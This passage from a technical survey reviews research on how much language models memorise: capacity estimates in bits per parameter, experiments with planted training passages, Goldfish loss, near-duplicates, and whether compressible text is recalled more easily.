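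The lowest estimate comes from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained models on strings of 100 random binary digits and found that capacity grew linearly with model size, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a string as 100 memorised bits once a model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. That accuracy requires only 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits per digit by the rate-distortion formula, so a string at the threshold might take up as few as 53 bits. A string at 85% accuracy, however, counted as zero bits, even though the weights held a good deal of information about it.

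| Study | Stored material | What counts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 64 random tokens | Bits saved on every token | 3.5–3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | 64 random tokens | Bits saved on every token | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | 64 random tokens | Bits saved on every token | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Random facts in biographies | Information about names and attributes | 2, or 1 after 100 exposures |
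| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved on the label | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 random binary digits | 100 bits per string at 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the figures of 2 and 3.6 into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That is a fair order of magnitude for well-trained models, but the range does not express uncertainty about a single constant, because the studies count different things and train for different lengths of time. Tan and colleagues found that stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered their measurements by 14% to 34%. The roughly linear growth of capacity with model size is much more consistent across the studies than the number of bits per parameter.

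### Does capacity grow exponentially with width?

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) varied the width of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. They found that the number of facts a transformer can store grows exponentially with its width, which seems incompatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

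The facts are random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with a single token for each entity and each relation. The model must supply the object when given the subject and the relation. For each data set, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, the researchers looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could get every fact right. Each model saw the entire data set at every step, for up to 40,000 steps, and an automated search tuned the learning rate, weight decay and training schedule for each data set.

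The number of facts grew about 1,100-fold across these data sets, but the minimum width rose only from 3.3 to 19 (averages over three runs). The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where d is the width and N the number of facts. A statistical test rejected a power law. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew much faster, roughly as N^0.75. They argue that too little tuning and too little training explain why earlier studies found linear scaling.

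The formula describes width, but most of the parameters are in the embedding table, which Basareh and colleagues count separately. At a width of d = 19, the table has about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total, and the rest of the network has 12d² + 15d, or 4,617. In the largest data set, identifying one of 16,640 entities for each fact takes 14.02 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. Storing all of this information outside the table would require 152 bits per parameter. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the rest of the network could hold at most 148,000 bits, so at least 79% of the information must be in the table.

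Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues report that the model stores 2.18 bits per parameter. For the six largest data sets, the values lie between 2.04 and 2.19. In their tests, they rejected the two curves they tried that keep rising and accepted two that level off.

A fixed budget per parameter in fact predicts a logarithm. Each entity has one row in the table and is the subject of three facts, which contain 3 log₂n bits if there are n entities. If each number in the row stores c bits, the row must be about

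d = 3 log₂n / c

numbers long. With c = 2.2 and n = 16,640, this gives 19.1, and the measured minimum was 19. New entities bring their own rows, and the existing rows need to lengthen only slightly to distinguish more possible objects. The total number of parameters therefore keeps pace with the number of bits, while the width grows only logarithmically.

Two other experiments in the same paper fit this budget. In one, the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary 48-fold by using fewer entities and more relations. The table could then hold much less, so the minimum width rose from 6 to 45. The published widths imply 2.17 bits per parameter with the largest vocabulary and 1.81 with the smallest. In the other, they kept the width at 8 and increased the number of layers from 1 to 16. The number of facts rose less than proportionally, from 730 to 4,850. Counting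 all the parameters, including the extra rows in the table, gives about 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer and 1.9 with 16.

The constant may still depend on architecture. A version based on OLMo-3, a newer design, stored 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 version needed a width of 14.3. The OLMo-3 version therefore stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it uses the same table for input and output, as the GPT-2 version does, or about 2.7 if it uses two tables.

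Most language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell many names with several tokens, so they cannot add an embedding row for every new entity. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic scaling holds for such models. It cannot hold indefinitely, because the number of parameters would grow only as (log N)² while the facts would contain at least N bits, so weights of any fixed precision eventually could not store them all.

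The same objection applies to a theorem they cite by Kajitsuka and Sato, which states that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. If each fact contains at least one bit, each parameter would have to store roughly √N bits. The tuning experiments raise a more practical problem for the earlier measurements, because they show how far a badly tuned model can fall short of its capacity.

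### A forecast for image models

If memorisation depends on the size of the data set relative to the model, researchers should be able to forecast it before training. Pai, Stančević and colleagues did this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026). They trained networks of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on 10 to 100,000 photographs. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

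When the models were trained on few photographs, nearly every image they generated was a copy. Copying stopped beyond a critical number of photographs, which was higher for larger networks. The researchers modelled this transition using model information, the mutual information between a trained model and an image it generates. Model information is high when an image reveals which training set its model used, and low when models trained on different photographs produce similar ranges of images.

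Formulas fitted to the three smaller networks predicted that the largest one, trained on 250,000 photographs, would produce no memorised images. This combination was outside the range of the earlier experiments. The network produced none, its model information was within 7% of the forecast, and a standard measure of image quality was within 15%.

The absence of copies at 250,000 photographs was easier to predict, because that was already above the predicted critical number. It is more impressive that the same fit came close to the share of copies at every smaller data set, including those where copying was falling toward zero. The study supports a limit that depends on model size, but it doesn't measure stored bits, so it cannot confirm a constant for language models.

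### Room for 0.06% of the corpus

Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 gigabits. If each token contains 3 bits of information, the corpus contains 45 terabits, and the weights have room for only 0.06% of it, or about 9.6 billion tokens, even if they store nothing else. The assumed 3 bits per token is close to the rate at which Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia in the experiment by Delétang and colleagues, which comes to 2.85 bits for a token of four bytes.

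The disagreement about the constant hardly affects this conclusion. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the share would be 0.009%, and at 4 bits it would be 0.07%. Duplicates matter more, because the 45 terabits include every copy of a passage, while the weights have to store it only once. If every stored passage occurred 100 times in the corpus, the 9.6 billion tokens would account for 6.4% of the training text.

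### Capacity or exposures

The capacity experiments repeat each item hundreds or thousands of times, whereas large language models are often trained on much of their corpus only once. Even a model with spare capacity may therefore fail to retain a passage because the passage occurs too rarely in training.

Morris and colleagues saw signs of this in one of their models. It stored about 3.6 million bits from most data sets, but only 2.95 million from a set of 4 million strings and 1.98 million from a set of 8 million. Because the number of steps was fixed, training repeated each string about 512 times in the smaller set and 256 times in the larger one. The researchers expected both totals to keep rising with more training.

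The number of passes a model needs to memorise data also depends on how much of its capacity the data takes up. Song and Ye found that memorising random labels took about 12.07 × e^(11.1f) passes, where f is the fraction of capacity that the labels take up. By this formula, a data set needs about 37 passes if it takes up 10% of capacity and about 3,100 if it takes up 50%. The formula implies that a larger model can memorise the same data in fewer passes, because the data fills a smaller fraction of its capacity. The fit covers fractions from 2% to 51%, so it does not show what happens when a model is nearly full.

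Models need more exposures to each fact when the training data also contains irrelevant text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much "junk" data. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the amount of useful information the models stored by a factor of 20. With 300 exposures, the amount was 3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk, and with 1,000 it was 1.3 times lower. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold without any more exposures, so the weights must have had room for many more useful facts than they stored without the token.

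Training can also leave capacity unused because it never shows the model the right answer. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers to training problems and compared two training methods on the same adapter. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the given answers, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers among those the model generates, it stored none. The model rarely or never generated the secrets, so it could almost never be rewarded for them.

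Nguyen and colleagues found that models can get better at memorising with practice. They trained models on 100,000 random strings, some of which appeared far more often than others. The models memorised the rarer strings later in training, but after fewer presentations of each. To test whether practice was the reason, the researchers replaced all the strings with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. After the switch, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some strings after a single presentation.

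The researchers call this effect meta-memorisation. The new strings had nothing in common with the old ones, so the models must have learned a reusable way of storing strings. Experiments on one-layer models suggest that the attention layer learned to represent the beginning of a string in a form that was easy to tell apart from others, even if the string was new, while the feed-forward layers held the content. By the end of training, a model had forgotten the original strings, but restoring its old feed-forward weights let it predict those strings better than chance again.

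Larger models also needed fewer presentations. This makes the first prediction, that larger models retain passages with fewer copies, harder to use as evidence for a capacity limit. If a large released model retains a passage that a small one loses, it may have more capacity, or it may store text after fewer presentations.

In single-pass training, limited capacity means a model must lose nearly all the detail in its corpus, but the number of exposures is probably the tighter limit for a passage with only a few copies. Filling 29 gigabits in one pass over 15 trillion tokens would take an average of only 0.002 bits per token, or 0.1 bits per 50-token passage. Storing this little about each passage could use up the whole capacity without making any passage extractable. Nguyen and colleagues did see a model memorise strings in one presentation, so a single exposure can store much more than this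 average. But they counted a string as memorised as soon as it passed the accuracy threshold, whereas a passage from early in pre-training must also survive all the training that follows.

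## Passages planted in training runs: repetition, dilution and timing

Experiments with random strings measure how much a model can store, but not what it keeps when ordinary text also takes up capacity. Natural text is a poor guide to the effect of repetition, because a passage that occurs 100 times on the web, such as a prayer, a software licence or a famous speech, is often unusual in other ways. Researchers therefore plant passages in the training data and choose at random how often each one appears. If passages with more copies are then easier to extract, the repetition must be the reason.

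### How many copies it takes

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind on Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers took 100 sequences of 256 tokens from web pages newer than the models' training data and inserted them at controlled frequencies. To find realistic frequencies, they first checked which natural sequences the models had memorised, counting a sequence as memorised if a model could continue it for 32 tokens from a prefix of at most 32. The smallest model memorised some sequences but not others when they occurred about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 training examples. In the largest model, 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once in every 5 million examples. Pythia's training run had about 300 billion tokens in examples of 2,048 tokens, so a sequence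 at that frequency would appear roughly 29 times. The other 6% are weak evidence that fewer copies are enough, since the model may be able to complete some of them without having memorised them, as Pythia could with a list of medical abbreviations before it had trained on it.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books. For each copy count from 1 to 128, they planted 500 book passages of 8,192 tokens. They prompted the models with the first 500 tokens of a passage and compared the greedy output with the next 500. Their main measure was Rouge-L, the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of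 the original. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18.

The group also measured how well each model predicted the true continuation. The table shows those results converted into approximate code lengths for the 500 tokens.

| Copies | Rouge-L, 1B model | Code length, 1B model | Rouge-L, 8B model | Code length, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 2,350 bits | 0.185 | 2,000 bits |
| 8 | 0.183 | 1,830 bits | 0.191 | 890 bits |
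| 64 | 0.522 | 85 bits | 0.888 | 16 bits |
| 128 | 0.744 | 36 bits | 0.965 | 9 bits |

Both models retained more of a passage as the number of copies rose, and the larger one needed fewer copies, consistent with prediction 1. The difference was even greater for exact recall of long texts. Given only the first 50 tokens, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 passages with 128 copies. The 3B model did so for three passages and the 1B model for none, though the 1B model reached 7,000 tokens for one passage.

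The code lengths also show storage that recall tests don't detect. When the number of copies rose from one to eight, the 8B model's code for a passage shrank by more than half, but its Rouge-L score barely changed. Training stored part of nearly every passage, even though the parts were useless for recitation until more copies filled the gaps. An ideal allocator would have stored some of the eight-copy passages completely and ignored the rest, which would have raised the average score well above 0.5.

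The better model memorised more mostly because it stored more at each exposure. It began with a slight advantage, because it already predicted book prose better and had about 15% fewer bits left to store. But the next seven copies shortened its code by about 1,100 bits, compared with 520 for the 1B model. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with random strings. Capacity alone can't explain the difference, because the 500 passages with 128 copies contain about 19 million bits in total, roughly 0.5% of what a 1B model can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

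The number of copies needed also depends on the test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of open models for studying memorisation, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They planted book and encyclopaedia passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

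In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on several benchmarks. With four copies, the 8B model's loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower, and models began to assign higher probability to the planted version of a sentence than to a paraphrase. Exact reproduction of the next 100 tokens did not rise measurably until 16 copies. This is the order expected from a bit count, since picking the right answer out of four takes at most two bits, whereas reciting 100 tokens can take hundreds.

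For the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues measured how well loss separates planted passages from similar ones they left out. The score is the chance that a random planted passage has a lower loss than a random omitted one, so guessing gives 0.5. For passages from little-read books, it was 0.54 with one copy, 0.56 with four, 0.73 with 16 and 0.996 with 64. A single copy therefore had a small effect on loss, too small to identify most individual passages.

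### The same copies in a larger corpus

Hubble also tests prediction 3, that dilution lowers verbatim retention. The 100-billion-token corpus is a random subset of the 500-billion-token one, and Wei and colleagues planted the same texts the same number of times in both. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when models were trained on the larger corpus.

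Dilution should matter only if the model's weights are full, and they were full according to the capacity estimates. At 3 bits per token, even the smaller corpus contains about 300 billion bits, ten times what the 8B model can store. The larger corpus contains fifty times what the model can store.

The theories of Gu, Pan and their colleagues make a more exact prediction. In both, the threshold for storing an item is a fraction of the training text, so a corpus five times as large should require five times as many copies. Wei and colleagues also conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on frequency relative to corpus size. However, they increased the number of copies by a factor of four each time, so it is hard to tell a fivefold shift from a somewhat smaller or larger one.

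The planted texts barely interfered with each other. Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models, each with only one of the three main groups of planted text, which were designed for studying copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination. Each model performed much like the one trained with all three groups. This is what a capacity limit would imply, since the planted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and would fill less than 6% of a 1B model's capacity even if every repeat took up separate space.

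### Order and forgetting

The order of documents doesn't affect the result of a compressor that processes the whole corpus before selecting what to store. But gradient descent processes one batch at a time, and each update changes weights that may hold earlier passages.

Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens, with the same planted texts and the same numbers of copies, but inserted the copies only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they fell in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model trained with copies spread throughout. In saved versions of the models, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when insertion stopped, and then declined.

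This result contradicts the ideal allocator more directly than any result from the capacity experiments. A passage with 256 copies in a deduplicated web corpus should be among the most valuable things a model can store, regardless of when the copies appear in training. Yet training without the passage for three quarters of a run was enough to remove it from the model.

Forgetting also complicates the evidence on dilution. In a longer run, more unrelated text separates the copies, and more follows the last one. Suppose that each copy leaves a memory trace of strength 1, which decays exponentially with the amount of text that follows. If n copies arrive evenly over a stretch of w tokens and a further g tokens come afterwards, the final strength is

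n × (τ/w) × (1 − e^(−w/τ)) × e^(−g/τ),

where τ is the amount of text over which a trace shrinks to 37% of its strength. The table uses 64 copies and an arbitrary τ of 20 billion tokens.

| Where the copies fall | Corpus | Final strength, in fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 100 billion tokens | 12.7 |
| Throughout | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 |
| First quarter | 100 billion tokens | 0.9 |
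| Last quarter | 100 billion tokens | 36.5 |

This simple model has no capacity limit, but it reproduces the direction of every Hubble result on dilution and timing. Retention in the model even depends on copies per token once the run is much longer than τ. The Hubble results therefore confirm that dilution lowers retention, but not that competition for capacity is the reason.

Forgetting and limited capacity could be parts of the same process, if new text overwrites old text because the weights have no room for both. In that case, a model with spare capacity should forget more slowly. Another way to separate the two explanations would be to plant the same copies in the last 25 billion tokens of a short run and a long one. If only forgetting matters, both models should retain the copies equally well, provided the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is the same. If capacity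 matters too, the model from the longer run should retain less.

A model can retain text it learns early in training if that text keeps recurring. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed sampled sequences through saved versions of Pythia 1B and found that much of the memorisation happened early in training. Repetition regularly reinforces passages that recur throughout a corpus, whereas the passages planted in the first quarter of Hubble's training did not appear again.

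Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, also affects verbatim retention. Xu and colleagues trained 1B models on the same number of tokens, in batches of 0.5 to 2 million. When passages were repeated many times, Rouge-L was up to 0.15 higher for the largest batches than for the smallest. A theory based only on copies, capacity and corpus size can't account for this effect.

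### Hiding tokens from the objective

All these experiments trained the model to predict every token. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two open Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with a different objective called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss. The model still reads the excluded tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. A fixed function of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to exclude, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model would soon learn the missing tokens from other copies.

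Goldfish loss changes the distortion measure so that errors on hidden tokens no longer count. Storing those tokens therefore has no value, however many copies of the passage there are, while storing the other 98% is as valuable as before. Compression theory predicts that a model will retain a frequent passage except for its hidden tokens. Greedy decoding should follow the original for about 50 tokens on average, until it reaches a hidden token, and then often diverge from the text.

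The Apertus team ran the best test on smaller models. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, using either the ordinary loss or Goldfish loss, and planted book passages up to 128 times. In this design, Xu and colleagues' 8B model reached a Rouge-L of 0.965 with the ordinary loss. Goldfish loss kept Rouge-L low at all three sizes, though it rose slightly in the 8B model at the highest copy counts. Goldfish loss did not reduce general ability. On Wikipedia text, the 8B Goldfish model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 12.44, compared with 13.15 for the ordinary model.

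Model capacity and the number of copies were the same in both arms, so the training objective must have caused the difference. This refutes any version of the compression view in which size and repetition alone determine what a model can recite, but supports the version in which a model allocates bits to whatever its training loss measures.

The result was even clearer in the full-size Apertus models. The team planted one set of Gutenberg passages early in training and another in a later stage, with 1 to 128 copies of each passage. With greedy decoding, the 70B model's Rouge-L was 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those with 128 copies. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive text, which can artificially lower the score, but sampling gave similar scores of 0.175 and 0.180.

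Recall here is too low for Goldfish loss alone to explain, so this result is weaker evidence for the effect of the objective than it first appears. With 128 copies, the longest unbroken match averaged 1.3% of the 500-token continuation, or six to seven tokens, compared with five for unseen passages. If the model had stored everything except the hidden tokens, matches of around 50 tokens should have been common.

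Dilution and forgetting probably account for much of the rest. 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens are about 180 times rarer than 128 copies in 83 billion. The planted passages also stopped appearing after about 12 trillion tokens, and the models then trained on some 3 trillion more. Without a model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens with the ordinary loss, nobody can tell how much Goldfish loss added. A more direct test of the theory would compare the surprisal of hidden and visible tokens within the planted passages. If the model stored the passages without the hidden tokens, only those tokens should remain hard to predict.

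Hernández-Cano and colleagues also saw a hint that the model retained early passages better than later ones, the opposite of the Hubble result. They caution that the two sets contained different texts, which may have differed in complexity. The pattern also comes from the most strongly memorised 5% of passages, where famous works that recur elsewhere in the corpus are likely to be overrepresented.

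### What counts as a copy

Goldfish loss failed mainly on those famous works. Of 10,672 planted probes, 22 had a Rouge-L of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web data contained many other versions of these texts, often with different line breaks. Whether the function hides a token depends on the 50 tokens before it, so an extra line break changes which tokens it hides. If two versions have independent gaps, the chance that both hide a given token is one in 2,500, so together the versions can teach the model the complete text.

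The ordinary loss also lets near-duplicates reinforce each other. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov and Meeus (2024) studied copyright traps, which are unique sequences that authors can add to their work to detect whether a model has trained on it. Developers can easily find and delete exact repeats of a trap, so they replaced some tokens in each repeat. Models memorised the trap almost as well as from exact copies when few tokens were replaced, and still much better than from a single copy when many were. Spreading out the replacements to minimise exact overlap made little difference.

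The value-per-bit formula can account for near-duplicates if n counts occurrences of each piece of information instead of whole documents. If 50 versions of a passage differ by a few words each, most of its tokens have nearly 50 copies, while each substituted word may have only one. Removing exact duplicates from a corpus can therefore leave the effective number of copies almost unchanged. Shilov and Meeus found many fuzzy duplicates in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, so studies that count only exact repeats probably understate how often a passage must be repeated before a model memorises it.

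Xu and colleagues found that training on word-for-word copies of a text can do little to improve a model's recall of it. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each planted passage with unrelated book text, left the rest intact, and tested recall of the intact part. With 128 copies, the 8B model's Rouge-L was 0.181, no better than for unrelated text. The model needed about 930 bits to encode 500 tokens, close to the 890 bits it needed for ordinary planted passages with only eight copies.

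The comparison is imperfect, because the model trained on altered passages was also much worse at predicting those that appeared only once. Still, the gap suggests that the model relies on the start of a document to recall what follows. Xu and colleagues' other tests support this. When they kept the passages intact but started the prompt slightly after the beginning, recall dropped sharply, and longer prompts only partly restored it.

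Whether two texts act as copies in training also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that different documents would make to a model's weights. In small models, documents produced similar updates when they shared many words. In more capable models, the updates became more alike for documents with the same meaning, such as translations, so paraphrases acted more like repeats. This need not help a model recite any of them, because paraphrases share meaning rather than exact wording. When Wei and colleagues planted reworded biographies instead of identical ones, the 8B model got better at answering questions from a person's name alone, provided there were many versions.

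Repetition can also use up resources that would have improved the model elsewhere. Kazdan and colleagues trained models on limited pools of unique documents and found that repetition did mild harm to small models, but the harm grew rapidly with model size. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) then isolated the effect of exact copies, measuring loss on unseen text rather than recall in models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but ranged from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated many times.

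The harm was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. For the 34-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. For a model ten times as large, it was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times, and that model performed like one trained on unrepeated data with 67% of the computation. One possible reason is that a small pool is easy to memorise, while a large pool with few repeats is nearly as useful as new text. The most harmful number of repeats was almost inversely proportional to model size, which would fit prediction 1 if the harm peaks where memorising the pool becomes worthwhile.

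The damage is larger than a shortage of space can explain. At 3 bits per token, the most harmful pool for the largest model would fill only about 1% of the model's capacity, so an ideal compressor could store the whole pool and leave nearly all the weights for everything else. The repeats also displaced 10% of the new text, but that is much less than the 33% loss in effective computation. Memorising a passage by gradient descent evidently does far more harm than the passage's length in bits would account for.

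## Whether compressible text is memorised more easily

Experiments with planted passages show how retention depends on the number of copies, but they reveal less about whether some texts need fewer copies than others. Prediction 4 is that a full model should lose unpredictable text that occurs only once. Prediction 6 is that a model should retain predictable text verbatim before unpredictable text when both have the same number of copies. A simpler claim, also common in the field, is that models memorise simple, low-entropy data more easily. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, cites an "Entropy-Memorization Law" as evidence for this claim.

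### A straight line from pooled passages

The evidence for this law comes from *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They sampled up to 300,000 passages from the training data of open models such as OLMo 2 7B. They gave each model the first 100 tokens of a passage, had it generate 50 more, and measured the edit distance between the output and the original. A distance of 0 means verbatim recall, and 50 means almost nothing matched. They excluded passages whose continuation largely repeats the prompt, because a model can copy those without having memorised them.

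The researchers then calculated the entropy of the 50 original tokens,

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the tokens that are x. One token repeated 50 times has an entropy of 0, and 50 different tokens have an entropy of log₂50, or 5.64 bits. Across 240,000 passages from the training data of OLMo 1B, the correlation between entropy and edit distance was about 0.6. Models did reproduce repetitive text more accurately, but a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variation unexplained.

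Huang and colleagues argue that 50 tokens are too few for a reliable estimate of entropy, so they pooled the passages:

1. Sort the passages by edit distance into 51 groups, from 0 to 50.
2. Combine all the original continuations in each group into one pool of tokens.
3. Calculate the entropy of each pool from how often each token occurs in it.
4. Plot the entropies of the pools against their edit distances and fit a straight line.

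The correlation rose to 0.945 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.972 for OLMo 1B, but was lower for some other models, including OpenLlama 7B at 0.814. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compressed the pools with zlib, a standard compression program. The correlation between compressed size and edit distance was −0.264 for OLMo 2 7B and −0.692 for OpenLlama 7B, so the pools that models recalled worse were, if anything, slightly more compressible.

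### Compressibility or variety

A pool of passages can have high entropy even if each passage is easy to compress. For passages of equal length, the pool's entropy is the average entropy of the passages plus the mutual information between a token and the passage it came from. This mutual information is large when the passages contain different words.

If 100 continuations each contain the same 50 tokens, once each, every continuation has an entropy of 5.64 bits, and so does the pool. If each continuation instead contains 50 distinct tokens that appear in none of the others, its entropy is still 5.64 bits, but the pool contains 5,000 equally common tokens. The pool's entropy is then 12.29 bits, and the extra 6.64 bits come entirely from variety across continuations.

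For OLMo 2 7B, the fitted line rises from 3.7 bits at a distance of 0 to 10.8 bits at a distance of 50. No single continuation can exceed 5.64 bits, so variety among continuations must account for at least 5.2 of the 10.8 bits. Huang and colleagues found that the number of distinct tokens in a pool grew exponentially with edit distance. When they divided each pool's entropy by the maximum possible for that many distinct tokens, the correlation changed from positive to −0.906.

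Pool size explains some of the variety. Models rarely reproduce a passage closely, so the pools at short distances contain few passages, and a pool of m continuations can't have an entropy above log₂(50m). The chat version of OLMo 2 7B never got closer than 6 edits to a passage. Its pool at that distance had only 15 distinct tokens, which limits the entropy to 3.9 bits, but the fit gives it the same weight as a pool with thousands of passages.

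Token entropy is also a poor measure of how predictable a text is. If each number is one token, the list from 1 to 50 has the highest entropy that 50 tokens can have, but a model that can count needs hardly any bits to encode it. A random series of 50 heads and tails has an entropy of only 1 bit per token, but no model can encode it in fewer than about 50 bits on average. Prediction 6 concerns surprisal under a model with general knowledge, which would be higher for the heads and tails than for the list.

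The line also appears for text the model has never seen, which is the clearest sign that it measures something other than memorisation. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on about 3,000 samples from LiveBench, a set of test questions newer than OLMo 2's training data, and found a correlation of 0.965. In one sample, the model's output was within two edits of the original because both were tables almost entirely of zeros.

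The researchers propose using the height of the line at distance 0 to tell whether a model was trained on a data set. In four comparisons of training and unseen text with Pythia 6.9B, the line was clearly higher for the training text in two and almost the same in the other two. In tests of different sampling settings, the pool of verbatim matches lay well off the line, so the line fits poorly for the passages most relevant here.

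Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict how well a model will recall a single passage, so the survey's wording goes beyond the evidence. The remaining evidence is the correlation of 0.6, which the researchers measured without holding the number of copies constant. Menus, licences and other boilerplate are both repetitive and widely copied, so the number of copies may explain part of the correlation.

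### Rare words in a deduplicated corpus

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with no duplicates to remove the influence of copies. They cut the text into 64-token sequences and deduplicated again, because 1% to 2% of the shortened sequences were identical. They then measured the unintended memorisation of each sequence.

The researchers scored each sequence by how rare its words were in the training data and found that rarity correlated strongly with unintended memorisation in a model with 20 million parameters. The most memorised sequences were not simple ones, and 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew in an otherwise English corpus. The sequence with the rarest words, a Japanese advertisement for a hostel, ranked third for memorisation. The model generated the entire sequence when given only the character 日.

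The researchers describe this model as trained past its capacity, but they report two different sizes for its training set, 65,536 and 260,000 sequences. If the model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, only the larger set would come close to filling it.

In the extraction tests, by contrast, models trained on very small sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell and then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences that the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that on a large enough deduplicated corpus, generalisation explains every successful extraction, meaning that the model could have completed those sequences without training on them.

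One of these findings suggests that models memorise unusual text best, while the other suggests that they reproduce only predictable text.

### Stored bits and exact recall

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Unintended memorisation is L − R, where L is a text's code length under the reference model and R is its code length under the trained model. The chance that the trained model outputs the text exactly, 2^(−R), depends only on R.

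The table gives a made-up example of each kind of text: a standard licence clause and a Japanese sentence in an English corpus. In both cases, training shortens the code by 90%.

| Text | Code before, L | Code after, R | Bits stored | Chance of exact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence clause | 12 bits | 1.2 bits | 10.8 | 44% |
| Japanese sentence | 400 bits | 40 bits | 360 | 1 in a trillion |

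The model stored 33 times as many bits about the Japanese sentence as about the clause, but only the clause counts as memorised under an extraction test. Neither result shows that training favours simple or complex text, because the model stored the same fraction of each text's bits. A model can't store more than 12 bits about a 12-bit clause, so predictable text can't rank near the top by stored bits. Unpredictable text is harder to extract because the model must store more bits to reproduce it.

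In the same study, Morris and colleagues tested extraction on real text and also tried to tell training sequences from unseen ones by their loss alone, a method called membership inference. For some models, membership inference worked almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5), although the same models could not complete a single sequence in the extraction test.

The difference in loss shrank as the corpus grew. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in the training set lowered the membership score from 0.96 to 0.55. This is the expected effect of diluting stored bits across more text, and the text contained no duplicates that could complicate the result.

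The Japanese hostel advertisement needs a further explanation, because a model that generates a whole sequence from one character must have stored nearly all of it, not just a large number of bits. One possible reason comes from the value-per-bit formula. If two texts appear equally often and each needs a 20-bit address, a stored bit has about 2.5 times as much value in a 400-bit text as in a 12-bit one, so an ideal allocator would store the less predictable text first. The character 日 may also have needed unusually few bits to serve as an address, since few other sequences in the corpus contained it.

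Prediction 4 is therefore right about most of the corpus, because exact recall of text that appears only once falls to the level of guessing as the data outgrow the model. But it needs correcting, because when all the text appears only once, the most unpredictable sequences are not the first to be lost, and some may be among the last.

### How hard a text is to identify

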